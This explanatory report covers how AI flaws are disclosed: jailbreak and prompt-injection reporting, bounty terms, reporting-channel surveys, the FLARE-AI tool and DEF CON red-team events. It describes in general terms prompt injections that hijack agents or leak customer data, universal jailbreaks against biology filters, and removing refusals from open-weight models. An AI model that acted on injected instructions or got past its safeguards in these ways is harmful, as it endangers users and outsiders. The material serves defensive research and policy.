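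The 3/n limit does not account for attackers rewording the prompt. A filter tuned to the reported prompt could pass 3,000 retests and still miss a paraphrase. The developer has to retest with variations it did not use to build the fix, and even then the limit applies only to the kinds of variation it thought to test.

### Who is affected

When a shared software component has a flaw, an administrator can usually check the version number to see whether a system is at risk. Lohn and Hoffman expected this to become harder with machine learning because many systems adapt to their users. A phone that learns its owner's face may accept a deceptive image that every other phone would reject, even if all the phones started with the same model. Security staff could not then identify the vulnerable devices by version number, and one patch might not work for all of them.

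Jailbreaks often transfer between different companies' chatbots, probably because the companies train their models on similar text in similar ways. No list of components shows which models share a weakness, so someone has to try the jailbreak on each one. Customisation matters less, but a business that adds its own instructions or training to a model may weaken a safeguard that holds in the original.

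Some software flaws also affect many companies' products, as MadeYouReset showed. The case for a coordinator is at least as strong with jailbreaks, but the coordinator would have more to arrange because the companies cannot all install one shared patch. Each has to adapt a filter to its own product and test it. Current bounty agreements are another obstacle because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they do not clearly allow a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company to report it to another.

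### Whether publication is safe

The debate over publication predates chatbot jailbreaks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible English, but withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on that field. The developers of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for study, argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to know the attack. One of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 objected that software embargoes often last only about a month.

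*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the arguments for disclosing software vulnerabilities also hold for AI research. Publication gives attackers little if they would have found the method anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders if they did not already know the method, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence easily. Software vulnerabilities largely meet these conditions. Many people search for flaws, so attackers are likely to find the same ones without publication. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

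Some vulnerabilities outside software are harder to fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is more like the lock problem than a software bug. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone and trick his company. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening telephone calls would require surveillance and cause false alarms.

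The two authors also suspect that the defenders are often large technology companies that could make the relevant discovery themselves, in which case mainly attackers would learn from publication. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases".

Shevlane and Dafoe write about research such as GPT-2, and only part of their argument applies to jailbreak reports. A jailbreak of a hosted model looks more like a software bug than a master key in two respects. First, a company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, as it can fix a website, which Shevlane and Dafoe count among the easy cases. Second, if simple public techniques are enough to produce universal jailbreaks, attackers can find many of them on their own.

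Publishing a jailbreak looks more dangerous considering who could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. For jailbreaks, that group is very large, since applying a published prompt may only require copying it. Also, neither fixing the flaw nor closing the attacker's account can take back what the attacker has already obtained, such as instructions for a weapon.

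Lohn and Hoffman nevertheless recommended including working exploits in disclosures more often. Users needed them to test their own systems, and attacks on machine learning were then so unreliable outside the laboratory that sharing them seemed to carry little risk. The judgement about reliability no longer holds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. Testing is still necessary, which is a reason to give the exact prompts to the people who run and check the models, and to give everyone else a general description after the fix, as the proposed clearinghouse would.

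### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can fix a model centrally only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot change or withdraw the copies. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filter and, with some further training, remove the model's refusals. Releasing a corrected version does not protect against people who keep the old one.

Lohn and Hoffman compare machine-learning systems that lack fixes to old, unsupported software. Britain's National Health Service was particularly exposed to the 2017 WannaCry attack because it still relied on Windows XP computers that had no patch available. The British government does not disclose flaws in unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design" software, reasoning that "there is no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". Lohn and Hoffman object that applying the same logic to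 machine learning would leave many users unaware of their risk, and they would rather tell users so that they can take their own precautions.

Warning the people who run a model makes sense for prompt injection, even when the model's weights are open. A firm whose assistant reads incoming email is the likely victim, so it wants to know about the attack and can limit what the assistant is allowed to do. In a jailbreak, however, the person running the model may be the attacker, and warning that person doesn't protect the people at risk, who are outsiders who have never used the model.

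Embargoing a jailbreak for an open-weight model until a fix is ready would do little to stop attackers, who have no reason to install the fix. Keeping the method secret permanently also achieves less than one would expect, because someone who can retrain the model to stop refusing doesn't need a jailbreak. The stronger reason for discretion is that the same prompt may work on hosted models, whose developers can still block it. A private report could also persuade the original developer to train its next model differently or keep the weights private.

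### Who decides what counts as a failure

Software makers also dispute reports, as they did over MadeYouReset. But a demonstration was enough to prove the React flaw, because anyone could watch the server run the attacker's program. A jailbreak produces only text, so somebody has to decide whether the text is correct and whether it helps an attacker more than a library book would. A security engineer usually cannot judge this when the text is about chemistry or virology.

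The developer often decides alone whether to fix a flaw, and cost affects the decision. Lohn and Hoffman describe a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3, its main model at the time. The company could have corrected the data and retrained the model for an estimated $4.6 million, but it decided that the bug was not critical enough to justify retraining. That may have been sensible, but it left users with the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility for security to move from vendors to users in this way, and they want reports to reach those who carry the risk. Many of them may not know they are at risk. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, says that too many organisations are oblivious to the weaknesses of the machine learning they adopt.

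One way to avoid arguing over definitions is to look only at the result. If a command makes a system leak private data, it has exploited a vulnerability, whether it went through a database or a language model. This test works well for prompt injection but fails for harmful advice, where no data leaks and the user gets exactly what they asked for.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), written by CERT/CC staff before most people had used a chatbot, works through a thought experiment in which machine learning flaws receive CVE numbers. This could be awkward for jailbreaks. If each prompt received its own number, the catalogue would fill with near-duplicates. If a number instead covered the weakness behind the prompt, the entry could stay open for years and apply to models from a dozen companies.

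The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, CERT/CC's parent body, formed an AI security incident response team without waiting for these questions to be settled. Its researchers saw an urgent need for one in the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny, who co-presented the team's early lessons at a 2024 security conference, sees the existing practices as something to adapt. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, she urges AI researchers to learn from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed".

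How much the disclosure process needs to change depends on the flaw. A coding mistake that lets an intruder into the computer running the model calls for an ordinary patch and notice. Prompt injection is harder to fix cleanly, but it has a recognisable victim and the attacker has violated a security policy. Jailbreaks fit the process least well, because people may still dispute whether anything serious happened, even once the flaw is fixed.

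### Disclosure under strain

The routine for handling software bugs is also under pressure, because AI systems now find bugs faster than people can check and repair them. The most quoted evidence is a February 2026 forecast by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST predicted a median of 59,427 new CVE entries for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. By June the estimate had risen to about 66,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) puts the count more than 46 percent above the original forecast and attributes the rise to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting.

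The 46 percent figure overstates how surprising the increase is. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counts 20,293 entries from January to April, where the model had predicted 13,873. But that prediction was part of a full-year forecast of 43,757, well below the median FIRST had published. A total of 66,000 is about 11 percent above that median and well inside the interval.

Gamblin, who co-wrote FIRST's June update, also found that more than half of the increase over the previous year came from GitHub, the code-hosting company, which was giving CVE numbers to existing advisories that lacked them. Flaws discovered by AI made up less than 1 percent of the total. He expected fewer than 1 percent of GitHub's further entries that year to need immediate action.

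These figures are poor evidence of a flood of AI discoveries, but they would also lag behind one. A CVE entry normally appears when a flaw becomes public, and the work builds up earlier, while maintainers check reports and write fixes. In Firefox 148, for example, Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found, and in version 150 it fixed 271 old bugs that a newer model had found. Mozilla employs engineers to handle this work, but many open-source projects have no paid engineers. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that FIRST's Eireann Leverett thinks the difficulty has moved from finding flaws to verifying them and coordinating the response.

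*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. Hathaway blames an industry that for decades put fast release ahead of secure design. AI models are now exposing the accumulated faults all at once. She argues that disclosure can no longer remain "a reactive or fragmented process". She calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate large-scale patching, and for sustained investment in automated repair, before adversaries use the same AI abilities to attack.

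OpenAI has responded to the strain by giving up fixed deadlines. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), published in June, sets out how the company will report bugs that its staff and AI systems find in other people's software. It leaves the timing of publication open by default because OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take maintainers longer to fix properly. Under the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), in the version dated September, a security engineer reviews every automated finding before OpenAI sends it. The company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer fails to act with due care.

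OpenAI can still threaten to publish a bug, but it sets no date for doing so. This helps volunteers who receive fifty reports overnight, and the human review should spare them some false ones. The lack of a deadline also brings back much of the open-ended arrangement that Google's researchers abandoned when they founded Project Zero. If attackers have similar tools, they are more likely to find a bug the longer it goes unfixed. Maintainers need more time just as delays become riskier for their users, and a coordinator that also handles jailbreaks will be asking for help from security staff who are already behind.

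## Surveys of the channels for reporting AI flaws

A coordinator can only pass on flaws that people report, and people need to know who will accept a report before they can make one. Two research teams have surveyed the available channels. One read the published policies of 264 companies, and the other compared twelve reporting systems and then built its own.

### Companies without a channel

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, drew their sample from lists of AI products from Gartner, a market research firm. The lists included makers of large models, makers of applications that generate text or images, and suppliers of tools for building AI. The researchers left out businesses that only put someone else's chatbot on their website. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web, and a collection of the standard contact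 files that many websites publish for security reports.

Researchers found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address, at 96 of the 264 companies (36 percent). Another 40 percent ran a bug bounty, 16 percent ran a disclosure programme without payment, and the other 21 companies gave a contact address with few or no rules. Only 8 percent of the companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68 percent of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning, whose products may be harder for outsiders to attack. The researchers may have missed some channels, but people trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

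A company with a channel for reporting software bugs may not want reports about its AI. Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. About two thirds of these 48 policies included a safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the policies that did not mention AI. A similar share committed the company to a response time, compared with 31 percent of the others. Experienced security teams probably explain these differences, rather than the mention of AI itself, because companies with such teams tend to write fuller policies and are also the most likely to have thought about AI.

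### Which flaws qualify

The survey's best-known percentages, those on scope, are based on far fewer cases than its sample of 264. Piao and colleagues collected 140 mentions of specific AI vulnerabilities from the policies and recorded whether the company accepted or excluded reports of each. The table gives the results for six groups. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model or its secrets by studying its answers to many queries. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

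| Kind of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of ordinary security goals, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Three of the eleven companies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them. That is 27 percent of those eleven, but only about 1 percent of the full sample. If two of the companies that exclude jailbreaks began accepting them, the share would rise from 27 to 45 percent, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures. Companies readily accept reports of attacks that endanger their customers' data or their own property. Google, for example, justifies including model extraction in its policy by citing the intellectual property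 in a model's design and weights.

The companies' reasons for excluding flaws largely match the difficulties of fixing and reproducing jailbreaks. Eight companies said that the flaws had no demonstrable security impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the behaviour reliably, and two that they could not patch it. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, but other people could be harmed if the jailbreak produces weapon instructions.

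Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws mostly pay the same as for other bugs. The team found 33 bounties with public information about rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same pay scale as for ordinary bugs, nine paid more for most AI flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Companies that say nothing

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups by how they approach AI vulnerabilities:

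- "Proactive" companies (46, or 17 percent) explain what they want to hear about AI flaws and where to send it.
- "Silent" companies (115, or 44 percent) have a channel but do not address AI in their policies.
- "Restrictive" companies (103, or 39 percent) either have no channel or refuse reports about AI.

The last label is misleading, because 96 of the 103 companies have no channel. Only seven refuse AI reports, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary. The proactive group is also mixed. Nine of its members, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, publish guidance specific to AI. Another 29 have only added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, which at the time included OpenAI, exclude AI issues from their bounties but name another place to report them, without a reward. The group boundaries are approximate. The 46 proactive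 companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 with a position on AI, but elsewhere the paper counts 48 that mention it.

Of the 115 companies whose disclosure policies do not address AI vulnerabilities, 49 host their policies on a bounty platform such as HackerOne, whose submission form offers AI vulnerabilities as a category. A researcher can select that category without knowing whether the company will treat the report as valid.

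Many application makers also build on another company's model, so they may be unable to fix a reported flaw themselves. Piao and colleagues recommend that these firms forward such reports to the model's developer or tell the public whose model they use. Otherwise, the finder may not know that another company developed the model, and that company may never learn of a weakness that affects all its other customers.

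### Policies that trail the attacks

Companies were slow to invite reports of attacks that researchers already knew about. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the survey explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. Tripadvisor's policy became the first to mention AI in December 2018, when it excluded the company's AI product from its bounty. Most companies took up the subject only after ChatGPT appeared. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70 percent of the AI mentions in policies but only about 45 percent of the research papers and recorded incidents in the comparison.

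The delay seems to have been shorter for prompt injection, though the evidence is weak. The paper credits the software company Asana with a note on prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but gives the note's date as March in one place and June in another. An error in one archived page could change the result because so few companies had written about AI by then.

The team also compared the policies with some 320 entries involving companies in the sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, yet only 5 percent of companies accepted reports of such problems. Someone who finds one of these failures will therefore rarely have a formal way to report it. The comparison doesn't prove that companies are guarding against the wrong dangers, because the database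 relies heavily on news coverage, and the press is more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive remark than a data leak that engineers quietly closed.

### Twelve systems, twelve sets of questions

Someone who finds the right channel still has to fill in its form, and may have to fill in several forms if the flaw affects several models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve of the most discussed reporting systems. OpenAI ran two of them, Anthropic and Google ran one each, and CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE ran three more. The others were three public databases of AI failures, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, and a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which some governments use internally.

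Three of the twelve channels let reporters remain anonymous, nine offered a route to publication, and eight had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. The forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 in MITRE's system.

The figure of eight should be treated with some caution because it is a count of stated processes. In practice, the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A company's rules can also differ between channels. The comparison lists Anthropic as having a route to publication because of its form for security vulnerabilities, but its jailbreak bounty forbids publication without the company's consent.

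From the survey and a round of interviews, the team identified five problems. First, the channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and even more did not know of CERT/CC. Second, the rules on scope are hard to interpret. Google, for instance, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its bounty. Each system also has its own categories of harm, so a report written for one is hard to adapt for another.

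The third problem is missing information. To reproduce a flaw, a developer needs to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a general text box. Recipients also said they prioritize a flaw partly by whether it is already public, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about this.

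Fourth, the systems do not exchange reports in a common format, so finders must send much the same information repeatedly. Fifth, possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when the sender means it as evidence, yet only one of the twelve systems, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on this.

Anyone can check the field counts against the forms. The claim that the forms discourage reporting has weaker support, because it comes from what people told the researchers. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, between June and August 2025. Several of the researchers work at organisations that receive reports or would relay them. In their comparison, the researchers also scored their own proposed solution favourably, using criteria they chose.

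### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source website that turns one submission into a report for many recipients. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the site stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

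The other two answers, about harm and misuse, determine which of four forms the reporter sees. If a researcher discovers that a planted web page could make a shopping assistant reveal a customer's address, but nobody has yet been harmed, the researcher answers "no" on harm and "yes" on misuse. The site then shows a vulnerability form that asks what access an attacker would need. If a chatbot has given a patient the wrong dose, the site treats the case as an incident and leaves out the questions about attackers. Harm that an attacker has already caused counts as a security incident, and a danger with no attacker or victim so far counts as a hazard.

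The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. This is a compromise between finders, who wanted as few questions as possible, and recipients, who wanted enough detail to act. Reporters can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, and a date for publication. The site shows the product's usage policies so that reporters can identify a rule the behaviour may have broken.

FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that other software can read it. The labels work like those in a STIX record of a cyberattack, and mark details such as the model, the severity of the flaw, and whether the finder intends to publish. A recipient's software can use them to sort incoming reports or convert the reports to its own format, so staff don't have to retype an email.

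Finally, the site suggests recipients, and the finder chooses which of them should receive the report. If the report names a particular model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report, so an intruder would find no store of unfixed flaws, but the project also has no ready record for following up.

One of FLARE-AI's connections leads to VINCE, the online platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and its sister team for AI security incidents review each report that arrives there. If they think the case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies whose products include the model, according to Carnegie Mellon University. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a notice. FLARE-AI saves the finder paperwork, but people at CERT/CC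 still have to check the report and negotiate its disclosure.

Reports to CISA are moving from VINCE to the agency's own successor system, VINCE-NT. A notice on CERT/CC's website gave 17 September 2026 as the launch date and required all reports to CISA to go through VINCE-NT after 17 November. The older VINCE remains open. Unless FLARE-AI connects to VINCE-NT, finders who want CISA to act will presumably have to file a second report.

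### What the demo could not yet do

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations through their separate forms could take a day or more. The demo reporting tool they built and released on 1 July shortened the writing, but it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suitable recipients and a file that the finder had to download and send.

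The project does not appear to have published usage figures since the launch. The paper's evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. The sessions uncovered confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. The sessions could not show whether more people will report flaws or whether developers will fix them sooner, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

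Specialists cited in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* expect FLARE-AI to struggle with irrelevant reports, and say it needs the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate cases. Apple's experience with ordinary bugs suggests that the worry about irrelevant reports is realistic. The company limited how many reports each researcher could submit after AI-written accounts of imaginary bugs flooded its bounty programme. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* recounts how the limit then stopped an Italian start-up from reporting a genuine flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac. With FLARE-AI, one worthless report could take up time at a dozen organisations. Security researchers whom the team consulted suggested software that recognises near-duplicates, which would help with repeated reports of similar jailbreaks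 but not with made-up flaws.

An official body could provide the authority that the reporting channels lack. According to El Destape, a US bill would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database.

### What participants in a bounty agree to

Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and some terms have changed since. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that its security bounty does not cover. Among other things, it pays for prompt injections that take over a user's agent, an AI system that can act for the user, such as by browsing the web. The attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and must work at least 50 percent of the time.

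This threshold makes triage cheap. If an attack works half the time and each try is independent, five tries will show it at least once with probability

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97 percent.

But the rule also excludes attacks that are well worth fixing. Suppose a prompt injection works only once in ten tries, and a criminal plants it in twenty emails. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

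OpenAI could accept reports of such attacks by requiring a minimum number of successes in a larger number of tries, but this would give its reviewers more work.

The programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are mild, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what any search engine would find. The company may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. Dangerous biological information falls under separate, private bounties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) accepted applications for two months from 23 April and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote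 OpenAI's terms as covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's filters and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. The company grades submissions by an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may store and publish the data they submit indefinitely.

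A working biological jailbreak is dangerous enough to justify withholding the prompt, but that danger does not explain why a participant needs permission to say, a year after the fix, that the filters once failed. Unlike an ordinary embargo, this restriction ends only if the company agrees, and a researcher who signs the agreement can no longer threaten to publish.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks requires no NDA, so this kind of secrecy is a choice. Anthropic also lists a public form for security vulnerabilities alongside its bounties, so whether a finder can publish depends on the kind of flaw as well as the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no leading developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic with a dedicated channel for reporting jailbreaks.

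### Safe harbor and the new state laws

Someone who finds a flaw but refuses to sign an NDA, or is turned away by a bounty program, may have no promise of protection from a lawsuit. Developers could promise this protection themselves, but doing so is voluntary. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced model legal language that companies can copy into their policies to protect good-faith research.

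Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI in seven American states, four of which have become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. They do not penalise researchers, but they all lack a safe harbor for authorised security research done with the help of an AI model.

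Disclose.io, a project that works on vulnerability disclosure, focuses mainly on people who use a model to test other systems, such as a consultant who asks a chatbot to interpret a scan of a client's network. It argues that the bills could hurt these people indirectly. A legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks would give a developer another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the target's owner has agreed. Disclose.io calls this an inference and concedes that the bills are about disasters with dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, far beyond any ordinary test, and that developers refused such requests before the bills existed.

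Connecticut's law comes closest to a remedy. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, that damages data or a system, so a test the owner has approved does not count. But the law does not forbid a developer to refuse the tester's request or suspend their account. The definition helps even less when someone tests the AI model itself, because the developer is then the owner and may withhold authorisation in its terms of use.

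### Rules written by the finder

Evaluators can also set their own disclosure terms, as security teams such as Project Zero do. Under requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, an evaluator must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities it discovers. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote its policy to meet this requirement.

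Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, whose first version dates from 27 August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities much as software researchers do. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and, if the system is already publicly available, go public within 60 days. It will extend that deadline only if both agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness, something the bounty NDAs do not clearly allow.

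Transluce's policy counts universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in safeguards against biological or cyber misuse as security vulnerabilities. A finding can therefore start a 60-day countdown under that policy even if it falls outside the developer's own rules. However, the definition requires that a specific and feasible technical fix exist, and Google doubts that one does, so a developer could argue that a jailbreak belongs in the policy's other category.

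Behavioural flaws make up most of what Transluce studies, including flattery, manipulation, deception and harm to users' mental health. Transluce makes no general promise to give developers advance notice of these flaws. It decides case by case, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, criminals gain little from the news, and customers who hear it at once can choose a safer product. However, a developer may first learn of a serious fault from the press, even if it could have fixed the fault quietly within a week.

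Some exceptions in Transluce's policy give developers an incentive to cooperate. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against researchers. It may also withhold some of the prompts that triggered a flaw, to check later whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the reported examples. The most important exception, which favours developers, is that an NDA Transluce signs to get privileged access to a system can override the policy. In that case, Transluce promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

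### Whether a report leads to a repair

A company's written policy does not reliably show how it handles the reports it receives. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, so Piao and colleagues class it as silent. Yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model issues from its bounty but gives an email address for reporting them, which would count as proactive in the survey. When Barton-Cooper sent his universal jailbreak to that address, he received only an automated reply.

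These single cases do not show how often either company responds. Other finders have had trouble too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google recommends for reporting jailbreaks. They could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. Gleave has personal contacts at several developers through his work at FAR.AI, but he reports that the developers still dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and do not guarantee a fix. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers reported a hidden-character attack to several providers of commercial language software, most of which did not fix it at the time.

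Project Zero can count how many software makers met its deadline because it records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. Judging the AI channels would require the same two dates for each report, plus a retest to check whether the fix worked. Neither survey collected those dates, and Piao and colleagues could not see private bounties or unannounced fixes. The NDAs at OpenAI and Anthropic also prevent participants from publishing their own records, so outsiders depend on the two companies to disclose how many biological jailbreaks their bounties have found and how long each one remained unfixed.

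## Public red-teaming events and bounties

Companies mostly keep the results of their bounties private. Public competitions leave a better record because their organisers usually want to publish, and some organisers have been frank about what went wrong.

### Eight chatbots at a hacker convention

DEF CON hosted the first Generative Red Team event in Las Vegas in August 2023, with chatbots supplied by OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a post for the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days. They worked through 21 challenges on subjects from hacking to misinformation. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants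 Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives the exact number of messages as 164,208.

Crouse (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers gave data from the event to the White House science office and a group of members of Congress interested in AI, as well as to the companies. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, later published an analysis written with staff from Google and the AI company Cohere. CyberScoop concluded that the models had wide gaps in their safeguards, but companies have long since replaced those models.

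### Testing a model against its own description

For the second Generative Red Team, in August 2024, AI Village, the volunteer group that hosts these events at DEF CON, had a different aim. It wanted to do more than collect one-off jailbreaks, so it tried out Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which defines a flaw as a departure from the developer's own documentation. Participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) gives the organisers' account.

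The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, so that testers would have plenty to attack. One of them, quoted in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, was that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer does not disprove such a claim, since a model that meets it exactly will still answer about five such questions in a hundred. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions and gets four harmful answers. If the model really refused 95 percent of the time, four or more failures would occur with a probability of only

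1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) ≈ 1.6 percent,

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three failures. Four failures in 20 are therefore good evidence against the claim, provided the tester reports all 20 answers. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not leave out the refusals.

Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by evidence, and inconsistent with the documentation. The panel gave a full review only to reports that passed quick initial checks. It sent most reports back at that first stage, usually because they showed a single instance of a familiar kind of failure instead of a systematic one.

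Participants could improve a report and resubmit it. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley recalls having to ask the organisers what a model card was. He then added nine prompts, the percentage of wrong answers and the claim he was disputing to his report. By closing time he had submitted six reports, and four had already earned a reward.

The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports the panel accepted. The smallest bounty was $50, so the panel could have paid for at most 148 reports, and the real number must be lower because some bounties were much larger.

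The panel changed the rules during the event. Many hackers were used to proving a vulnerability with a single example and resented being told that one was not enough, so during the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. This kept people interested, but they could produce $50 jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying the small bounty for jailbreaks. One security engineer objected to both the original standard and the later restriction, but he kept going, learned to build systematic cases, and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

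The winner of the prize for best single submission, who wrote the CSET account, also began with a jailbreak. After an organiser explained the difference between a flaw and a vulnerability, the winner realised that the target was the model card. The card implied that OLMo suited all common uses, and it did not exclude legal advice. When the winner asked OLMo to summarise a nonexistent Nevada bill on AI and food hygiene, it supplied a bill number and described the bill's purpose. The winner submitted eight such prompts with their success rates, and the panel asked for 20.

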